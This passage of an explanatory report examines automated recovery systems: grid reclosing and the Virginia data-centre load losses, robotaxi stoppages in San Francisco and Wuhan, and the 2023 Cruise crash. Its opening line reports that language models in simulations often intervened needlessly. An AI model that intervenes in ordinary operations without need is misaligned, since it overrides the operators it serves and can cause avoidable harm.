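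The aircraft record offers little support for AI planners that diagnose a fault and devise a response. The language models in Alhazmi's simulations often intervened needlessly, whereas Auto GCAS intervenes only when almost no alternative is left. The record better supports the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, tested manoeuvre backs up the AI.

### Switching a line back on

In grid engineering, a fault is an event such as a short circuit or a broken wire. Many faults on overhead lines are brief. Lightning may send current through the air between a wire and its tower, or a branch may touch two wires and fall away. Circuit breakers at the ends of the line open within a fraction of a second, the current stops, and the hot, conducting air that carried it disperses. The line can then carry power again.

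Automatic reclosing takes advantage of this by closing the breakers after a pause to re-energise the line. If the fault has gone, supply returns and customers may notice only a flicker. If the fault is still there, current surges into it again and the breakers reopen. After a set number of attempts, they lock out, which means they stay open until someone has dealt with the problem.

The equipment closes the breaker without first diagnosing the fault, so each attempt is both a repair and a test. Each failure makes it more likely that the fault is permanent, so later attempts are less worthwhile. Suppose that 80 of every 100 faults are brief and 20 are permanent, and that the first attempt succeeds for 72 of the brief ones. Of the 28 faults that remain, only 8 are brief. If a second attempt succeeds for 4 of those, a third can restore at most 4 of the remaining 24 lines. In the other 20 or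 more cases, it only sends another surge into the fault and causes another voltage dip for everyone nearby.

Successful reclosing can also hide a problem. A branch that touches a line whenever the wind blows may cause a series of brief faults, with reclosing restoring power after each one, until the wire breaks. The protection equipment can record every operation, but the records help only if the utility treats repeated successful reclosing on a line as a reason to inspect it.

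### Re-routing supply around the damage

Reclosing cannot restore a line with a tree lying across it. A self-healing network limits how many customers such damage affects. In a hypothetical example, a line supplies 1,000 homes in four sections of 250. Remotely controlled switches separate neighbouring sections, and another at the far end can connect the line to another line nearby. A tree falls on the second section, and the breaker at the substation cuts off all 1,000 homes.

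Sensors show that the surge passed through the first section but did not reach the third, so the software locates the damage in the second section and opens the switches on either side of it. It then restores the first section from the substation and the last two from the neighbouring line. If this takes one minute and the repair takes two hours, the homes lose 30,750 minutes of supply (250 × 120 + 750 × 1), compared with 120,000 without the switching.

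The transfer helps only if the neighbouring line has enough spare capacity for another 500 homes. Otherwise, it may overload that line and cut off its customers too. A faulty sensor could also cause the software to locate the damage in the wrong place and re-energise the broken section.

Such networks can improve a utility's statistics more than its customers' experience. Utilities commonly leave very short interruptions out of their main reliability figures, so the 750 homes in the example that lost power for a minute might not be counted. That is fair for most homes, because a one-minute interruption does them little harm, but a factory whose machines stop when the voltage dips may take hours to restart.

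This kind of software can run on fixed rules and ordinary power-flow calculations. AI could help when several lines fail at once and there are very many possible switching plans.

### When reclosing can start a fire

A breaker that has just opened cannot detect whether a branch has fallen clear of the line or a wire is lying in dry grass. If a wire is on the ground, reclosing the breaker re-energises it, and the sparks can start a fire. In fire-prone regions, utilities therefore disable automatic reclosing in dangerous weather and send a crew to inspect the line before switching it back on. Some also make the protection more sensitive, so that it cuts the power sooner when something touches a wire. Both measures cause more or longer outages, which put people who depend on electric pumps or medical equipment at risk.

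The theory section's rule for uncertain diagnoses explains why using the same reclosing equipment can be right on one day and wrong on the next. In an invented example, a successful reclosing causes no harm, leaving the line off causes 1 unit of harm, and reclosing onto a permanent fault causes 2 units in wet weather and 1,000 in a dry wind. Reclosing is then worthwhile if the chance of a permanent fault is below 50% in wet weather, or below 0.1% in a dry wind. If 20 of every 100 faults are permanent, the utility should use reclosing on the wet day and disable it on the dry one, because a mistake does more damage on the dry day even though the equipment distinguishes faults equally well on both.

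### Six dips in 82 seconds

The Virginia case began with a small failure at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. A lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent fault. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Its *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, reconstructs the events that followed the fault.

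The line was set to try reclosing three times at each end. Both ends closed together on the first attempt but a few seconds apart on the later ones, so each end then caused its own voltage dip. During the dips, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

| Time after the first dip | Cause of the dip | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Original fault | 42 ms |
| 0.5 s | First attempt, both ends | 66 ms |
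| 15.9 s | Second attempt, end A | 58 ms |
| 21.3 s | Second attempt, end B | 50 ms |
| 76.2 s | Third attempt, end A | 66 ms |
| 81.7 s | Third attempt, end B | 59 ms |

The protection detected and cleared the fault correctly all six times, and the low voltage lasted about a third of a second in total. Yet about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, left the grid, and most of it stayed off for hours. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of the data centres.

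The data centres had their own automated recovery: uninterruptible power supplies that switch the computers to batteries or a flywheel-driven generator when the voltage dips. Battery systems usually return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but flywheel systems start a diesel engine and typically need someone to switch them back by hand.

Some sites also counted dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, a site switches to backup power and stays there until staff reconnect it. This is reasonable for a single building, since repeated dips may mean the supply is about to fail. But the utility's reclosing produced the third dip less than 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load then disconnected from the grid. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing and the dip counting.

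Different settings on either side could have changed the outcome. If the utility had waited more than a minute between the first and second attempts and kept the later intervals unchanged, a scheme that needed three dips within a minute would not have triggered. However, customers would have waited longer for power whenever a brief fault outlasted the first attempt.

NERC's investigators did not know about the counting schemes at first. According to Bauer's slides, *Data Center Event* (2025), they were puzzled when the load did not return at once, and learned of the lockout in a call with the data-centre industry. The loss was spread over about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, and none accounted for more than 85 megawatts. A utility that studied each site separately could have missed the risk, because it came from many sites reacting in the same way.

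The immediate harm was slight. With less demand, the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting voltage-support equipment. NERC says neither reached a worrying level, but that the risk grows with the number of data centres.

In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon, argues that no individual setting was wrong, but that the industry had copied the same designs from campus to campus without coordinating them with the utilities' reclosing. Savalia wants data centres to abandon counting schemes that keep a site off the grid for hours, and utilities to publish their reclosing sequences. This is an industry insider's opinion, but it fits NERC's findings.

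### What happened after the review

In its review, NERC asked utilities to consider the possible loss of such loads when they set up automatic reclosing. In February 2025, a month after the review was published, a tree struck another 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and a similar amount of load moved to backup. Dominion, the local utility, put the amount at 1,800 megawatts, and PJM, the regional grid operator, put it at about 1,500.

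Dominion then worked with data centres to adjust the settings that trigger a transfer. When a fault occurred on the same line in June 2025, about 1,300 megawatts again moved to backup, but all of it returned within 20 to 90 seconds, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025). Dominion credits the new settings. Sharing a line makes the two faults easier to compare than most in field records, though they may have differed in other ways, such as the number of voltage dips.

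The improvement did not prevent a larger event. On 22 July 2026, a wire pulled free from its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. Dominion's preliminary timeline, presented to PJM's operating committee with *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), records a loss of 2,970 megawatts of demand 24 seconds after the line first opened, while the breakers' attempts to restore it were still under way. That loss raised the grid's voltage, which led more data centres to switch to backup and removed another 1,099 megawatts about a minute after the first loss.

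PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, its largest such drop. PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. Wharton says the likely cause was the data centres' sensitivity to voltage. Dominion says they left the grid "during the reclosing events", but its preliminary findings do not establish whether counting schemes were responsible again. The second wave shows a different danger, because one group's successful recovery created the condition that triggered the next group's recovery.

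Regulators have moved from advice towards binding rules. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (May 2026) listed seven actions for grid companies, after an earlier survey had found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. The actions include collecting data centres' protection settings, using them in simulations, installing fault recorders and, where possible, testing each site with the voltage 10% above and below normal. The companies had to report their progress but face no penalty for not carrying out the actions.

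In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the draft rules covered computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the commission in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The first set of standards will not specify which voltage dips a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting from the grid; PJM expects that requirement in 2027.

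The 50-megawatt threshold may exclude smaller sites that share a design and could disconnect from the grid at the same time. In the 2024 event, the average loss per connection point was about 25 megawatts, though some sites have several connection points and will exceed the threshold in total.

### What the records leave out

Aircraft and grid records are best at showing that a mechanism can work or fail in real conditions, and much worse at showing how often it does. The Auto GCAS totals don't include the hours flown by aircraft that carry the system. Fifteen saves would also be stronger evidence of reliability if those aircraft had had no ground collisions than if they had had fifteen. Autoland's record is even weaker evidence of reliability, because a system that worked only half the time would still have had an even chance of succeeding in its first emergency.

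Fair comparisons are also hard to find. The Air Force could compare ground collisions per flight hour in F-16s with and without Auto GCAS, but the aircraft that received it first may have flown different missions, and pilot training may have changed over the same years. Utilities tend to install self-healing equipment where outages are frequent or there are many customers. If they install it after an unusually stormy year, a later fall in outages could come partly from better weather.

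Near misses are the hardest to count, because the organisation that experiences one may record it as a success. Savalia notes that a data centre's own log shows nothing wrong when its backup takes over and the computers keep running. The grid operator notices the drop in demand only if enough sites disconnect at once. A reclosing that restores a line for the tenth time in a month, or a conscious pilot who overrides a needless pull-up, may likewise leave only a log entry that nobody has a reason to read. NERC's request for fault recorders at data centres should make more of these events visible if utilities and data centres compare their records.

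## Field records from robotaxi fleets

Robotaxis use learned software to interpret the road, and hundreds in the same city run the same software. When the software is uncertain, the car often stops and sends a request for guidance to a person. This usually works when a single car stops, but in San Francisco in December 2025 and Wuhan in March 2026, many cars stopped at about the same time and blocked the roads.

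### What a car does while it waits

A driverless car that is unsure or damaged can carry on, pull over, stop in its lane or ask for remote assistance. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* judges how autonomous a car is by what it does while it waits for that assistance. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition qualifies for SAE International's level 4, at which the driving system handles its own fallback. Smith argues that a car may belong at level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback, if it merely pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

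When a car run by Waymo, the largest US operator, needs help, it sends a specific question to remote staff, who do not watch the cars continuously. The driving software can accept or reject their advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, which is enough only if the cars seldom send questions. Outsiders cannot check how often they do. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven US companies how often their cars request help, and all seven refused to answer.

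The same report describes a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Every company had assured the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. One case cannot show how often this protection fails, but it shows that a car's software may accept a human error it could in principle have rejected.

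Several companies said that a car that loses contact with its remote staff tries to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by stopping at the side of the road. If the car cannot get there, who is at risk depends on where it stops. Passengers stuck in the middle lane of an elevated road cannot safely walk away. In a narrow street, the passengers may be safe, but the car may block an ambulance behind it.

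The harm from stopping also depends on how many cars stop. Drivers can steer around one stationary car, but Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so some could not move until others had. In the theory section's rule for uncertain diagnoses, the loss from stopping, S, was fixed. For a robotaxi, S grows as more of the fleet stops nearby, so software that treats each car in isolation will underestimate S.

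### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

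Two documents sent to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services, give more detail. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January, and the city replied in February with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The start time of the main outage in this timeline comes from the utility, as reported by Smart Cities Dive (2025).

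| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark signals detected |
| 1:09 p.m. | Main outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation start to far exceed their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
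| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. In its summary of a later city hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports at least 63 retrievals. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, not cars.

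These figures do not give a failure rate at dark signals. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' behaviour, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received. But a forty-minute stop counts the same as a two-minute one, and Waymo has not released the durations or locations.

The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire in Chinatown, a Waymo car blocked a street and held up an additional fire crew. A dispatcher called the company to have the car removed and was still on hold ten minutes later. Seven reports involved stalled Waymo cars blocking public transport, including one case in which a transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

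Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. At the city hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The hotline was the backup for clearing a stalled car, so the same overload impaired both the recovery and its backup. This is a common-cause failure like those in the theory section, but it arose in staffing rather than in a computer.

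The city warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, yet firefighters had to move one at the substation more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. That car may have stopped for a different reason, so the backlog may not explain every blockage.

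### How a backlog forms

Invented numbers show how quickly such a system can fall behind. Suppose that 20 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so together they clear 40 a minute. On a normal evening 10 requests arrive each minute, and somebody is nearly always free to answer. During a power cut, 60 arrive each minute. After t minutes the number waiting is

Q = (60 − 40)t.

After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting. At 40 requests a minute, a new one will wait 15 minutes. The wait passes two minutes once the overload has lasted four minutes, so from then on every new request leads to a stop long enough to meet the commission's time threshold.

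The queue takes time to clear after the service is suspended. If requests drop back to 10 a minute after half an hour, the assistants reduce the queue by 30 a minute and need another 20 minutes to empty it. This may partly explain why the city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended rides, although people also tend to report a blocked street only after it has been blocked for a while.

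A real queue would eventually stop growing, because cars that are already waiting do not send more requests, but by then most of the fleet would be standing still.

In this example, ten more assistants would be just enough to keep up with demand. Halving the number of requests would also prevent the queue, without extra staff. If the company suspended rides after five minutes in response to an alarm, 100 requests would be left waiting instead of 600. The order in which assistants answer requests also matters, because in a first-come, first-served queue a car blocking a fire engine waits behind cars that aren't blocking anyone. Smith suspected poor management of the queue before Waymo had explained what happened, and the company later told the city that it had introduced a form of triage.

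### What Waymo changed, and what its critics say

Waymo's filing describes two technical changes. An internal alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights, so they can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Both changes address the mechanism in the queue example, but the filing gives no test results.

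The second change means that cars cross more dark intersections without a human check. Waymo introduced these checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", and many may be unnecessary. But police often direct traffic by hand when signals fail, as they did that evening. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because they handled such intersections badly. A car that requests fewer human checks could therefore do worse in the conditions for which Waymo made the change.

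Philip Koopman, the safety researcher cited earlier on the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the San Francisco stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the event was foreseeable because California loses power "all the time".

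Some experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In its filing, Waymo attributed the problem to the volume of requests and did not mention a lost connection. The cause matters because extra staff can shorten a queue of requests but cannot help a car that is unable to reach them.

Regulators have done little to settle the question, so the explanation of the backlog still comes mainly from Waymo. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company declined to say how many cars had stalled at a CPUC conference in early January, though Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later. At the city hearing in March, Waymo apologised but would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. In September a commissioner proposed a first set of rules in the same CPUC proceeding. The proposal, CPUC's *Track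 1A Decision* (2026), covers matters such as permits and airports but has no section on the power cut.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, many robotaxis also stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, China. The outage affected at least 100 cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, according to a police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and later said nobody had been injured, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some cars standing in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

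How stopping affected passengers depended on where the car stopped. A passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) waited ten minutes after the car turned a corner and stopped, reached customer service within seconds of pressing the emergency button, then opened the door and walked away. Passengers on elevated roads could not walk away, and Gioino (2026) reports that some were trapped for up to two hours.

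The Chinese commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026) attributes the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Customer service likewise told the passenger that the network had failed. But according to FintecDaily, Baidu had still not published the cause or its corrections by early September, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

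San Francisco's cars could reach the remote staff but had to wait for an answer, while Wuhan's cars may have lost the connection itself, in which case more staff would not have helped. In both cities, every car depended on a service that the whole fleet shared. Hundreds of cars with separate computers and brakes can still fail together if they all need the same connection or the same few dozen people. A car that could find a safe place to stop without outside help would have done less harm in either city. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to manage without remote assistance when it fails.

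After the stoppage, China suspended new robotaxi permits. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China lifted the suspension in July. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan's outskirts in August. The quieter roads there reduce the harm if the cars stop again, but the return to service does not show that Baidu has removed the cause.

### Driving errors that recovery cannot correct

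Many of the complaints about robotaxis in 2026 concern cars that did not recognise a problem. In July the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. The letter lists cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, as well as cars that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). It gives no figures for how common either problem is. Texas had already moved to tighten its rules by late June (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026), and California will penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

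California's freeway ban also arose mainly from driving errors. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of Route 101 closed for construction. On Interstate 280, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways starting 11 November. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that cars had continued to enter construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

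The company then paused freeway driving in all its US markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped its freeway rides in California. The recall on 20 November covered closed freeway lanes as well as hand-directed intersections. It does not take cars off the road, because Waymo corrects the fault with a software update.

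| Event | What the cars did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Waited in traffic for remote advice | Recovery |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Stopped in place, reportedly after losing their connection | Recovery |
| School bus | Followed incorrect remote advice | Recovery |
| Route 101, November 2026 | Entered a closed construction zone | Driving |
| Interstate 280, 2026 | Tried to pass a police traffic break | Driving |

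These types of failure need different remedies. More remote staff and better places to stop would reduce the harm in the first two cases, but they wouldn't help when a car drives into a construction zone without detecting a problem, because it never sends a request for help. The types can also combine, as when the Cruise robotaxi misinterpreted a collision in 2023 and then pulled over. Programming cars to request help more often might prevent some driving errors, but it would also lengthen the queue of requests during the next power cut.

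### What the crash comparison leaves open

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company made this comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Even so, the difference is large enough, over enough miles, to be good evidence that the cars prevent many injuries on ordinary days.

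The comparison counts only injury crashes, so it leaves out the kind of harm at issue in San Francisco, such as a patient getting worse because a stationary robotaxi has delayed an ambulance. The freeway incidents of November 2026 fall outside the period of the analysis, but the cars on Route 101 would not have affected the figure anyway, since nobody was hurt.

Every million miles a fleet drives adds evidence about the rate of ordinary crashes, because they mostly happen one at a time. But a citywide power cut is a single event, whether it affects ten robotaxis or 829. A fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles and still encounter too few such events for anyone to estimate how much harm they do.

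An invented example shows how much that harm could matter. Suppose human drivers in a city would have 1,000 injury crashes a year, each hurting one person, and driverless cars covering the same distance have 180, preventing 820 injuries a year. Suppose that once every 20 years an earthquake leaves the fleet blocking the roads, and 1,000 people come to harm because help arrives late. That averages 50 people a year, so the driverless cars are still much safer overall. They would lose their advantage only if the blocked roads harmed more than 16,400 people (820 × 20) in each earthquake. That threshold would be lower if those harms were more serious than a typical crash injury.

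The harm from simultaneous failures would therefore have to be very large to outweigh a benefit this large, but crash statistics cannot measure that harm. A fleet that can clear the road without help would still prevent the crashes, so a city does not have to give up the safety benefit to avoid blocked roads. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials to take part. Such drills could measure how long a stalled fleet takes to move out of an ambulance's way, which cannot be learned from more miles of ordinary driving.

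## The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. The car injured her by moving, unlike the robotaxis that blocked streets in San Francisco and Wuhan by staying where they were. Its cameras and sensors recorded the whole sequence, so investigators could reconstruct it in unusual detail.

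Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how its staff had informed regulators. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Koopman then merged the reports' timelines and used the combined timeline to criticise the car's design.

### From the first collision to the final stop

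The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman entered the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking. She tumbled onto its bonnet and roof, then fell into the robotaxi's lane, and the Nissan's driver fled.

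The table gives times in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph; the robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
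| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software registers a wheel fault and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | Final stop, after about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph |

The car stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Emergency crews arrived within nine minutes and spoke to the remote staff through the car, telling them to keep it in place. The crews then lifted the car off the woman with heavy rescue tools.

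### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software could keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had taken the impact and how severe the collision seemed. The car was designed to make an emergency stop if it hit a person head-on, but to pull over in the lane nearest the kerb after a side collision. Engineers presumably reasoned that someone struck by the side of a car would be beside it rather than under it.

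The software used the woman's last tracked position to work out where the impact had occurred. It had tracked her accurately until the Nissan hit her, but then lost and regained her several times as she tumbled. Just before the robotaxi hit her, its own body hid most of her from its lidar (laser-ranging) sensors, which could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side collision, although the front bumper had hit her.

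The car pulled over because the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was, not because it had failed to recognise her as a person. When choosing a response, the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent loss of the label "pedestrian" made no difference to what the car did after the collision.

A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the lane nearest the kerb, so it could have completed its pullover by staying still. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and drove the car on to find another. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed in place with a correct map, even though the software had misclassified the crash as a side collision.

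Exponent describes the program that predicted other road users' movements as a deep neural network, but the instruction to pull over after a side collision appears to have been a rule that engineers wrote. That rule acted on a very uncertain estimate of the woman's position. Exponent mentions no step at which the software checked how reliable the estimate was, though Cruise redacted much of the technical detail. Under the theory section's rule for uncertain diagnoses, a pullover was justified only if it was nearly certain that nobody was under the car, because pulling over with someone there would do far more harm than blocking a lane.

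### A second wrong diagnosis stopped the car

The software could have moved the car up to 100 feet (30 metres) to find a place to stop. The car stopped after 20 feet (6 metres) because its left rear wheel was spinning on the woman's leg at a different speed from the other wheels. According to the law firm's report, as quoted by The Autopian, a diagnostic program interpreted the difference as "a failed wheel speed sensor". This put the car into a degraded state, Cruise's term for reduced driving ability after a fault, which required it to stop.

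Exponent calls this stop immediate, but Koopman points out that Cruise's description of the degraded states provides for gradual slowing in such a case, which fits the three seconds the car took to stop. Even so, the false alarm probably spared the woman a lot more dragging, since another 80 feet would have taken at least seven seconds at the car's top speed during the pullover.

The car drove on because its software wrongly diagnosed a side collision, then stopped because the software wrongly diagnosed a sensor failure. The second error helped because stopping was also the right response to the real problem. A stop can be useful even when the software has misdiagnosed the problem, but a pullover is safe only if the software has correctly identified what surrounds the car.

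No part of the system checked for a trapped person. The left side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so they did not affect the car's behavior. If the wheel had turned freely, the car might well have kept driving.

### What the car could have avoided

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and to miss her completely it had to start braking by that moment, which left no time to react. A human driver would have done no better, because people typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop from that speed. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had 2.9 seconds, but by Exponent's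 figures for unexpected hazards at night, even a quick driver would have needed 3.1 seconds.

Koopman's analysis starts before the Nissan hit the woman. While she was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predictions were consistent with that collision, but it checked only whether the Nissan or the woman would enter the robotaxi's path. Once she had fallen into that path, the software took another half second to command braking. Exponent agrees that earlier braking could have made the robotaxi's impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

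The two analyses are compatible because they address different questions. Exponent asks whether a reasonable driver could have avoided the collision once it became likely, while Koopman asks whether a more cautious car would have been in that position at all. They also agree about the pullover. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Judged against a human driver, the car can therefore be excused for the first impact but not for the dragging.

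Cruise opened its blog post announcing the reports by emphasizing the role of the hit-and-run driver, who had launched the woman into the path of a car that "unavoidably struck her". Cruise also acknowledged the side-collision error and the map error. Its account of how the crash began is right, since the police found the Nissan's driver most at fault. But "unavoidably" is stronger than Exponent's finding that the collision "may not have been avoidable", and the Nissan driver's fault does not explain why the robotaxi moved with someone underneath. Koopman argues that robotaxis must be able to respond reasonably to dangers that other people create, because such dangers are a normal part of traffic.

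Koopman also advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports show Cruise in the most favourable light possible, which is a reason for caution about how avoidable the first impact was. This possible bias matters less for the pullover, because Exponent's findings about it count against Cruise, which paid for them.

### Would waiting for remote staff have helped?

Koopman (2024) argues in a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, that Cruise could have avoided the dragging if its cars had waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, so the car would have had to wait only about three seconds longer for them to connect.

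It is less clear whether that person would have understood the scene in time. The video reached staff with a slight delay. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one operator said that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Neither gave Quinn Emanuel an interview, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team still rated it a minor collision, apparently because remote staff had described it that way.

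Waiting would therefore have worked best if the car had to stay still until someone confirmed that moving was safe. If it had moved whenever staff didn't object within a few seconds, a confused operator could have let the same injury happen.

### Why the pullover took so long to come to light

Cruise's managers spent the first night correcting news reports that blamed their car for the whole crash. The first videos from the car, 3 and 14 seconds long, did not show the pullover. Luu recounts in notes on the law firm's report that a contractor at the scene noticed blood and skin on the road that showed the car had moved, and that the full video was ready at 2:14 a.m. but employees were not notified for another four hours. At 3:45 a.m., an employee who had looked through the remote centre's data sent the first clear internal message about the movement.

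Cruise staff did not point out the pullover when they briefed state and federal regulators later that day. They relied on the video to show it, but the connection kept failing, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles says the footage it saw ended at the first stop. City officials who watched the video without interruptions noticed the pullover and asked about it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but its first two written reports to the agency omitted the pullover, which it did not include until early November.

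Engineers had asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise's driverless cars stayed in service with the same collision software for another three weeks.

### The recall and the cost of staying put

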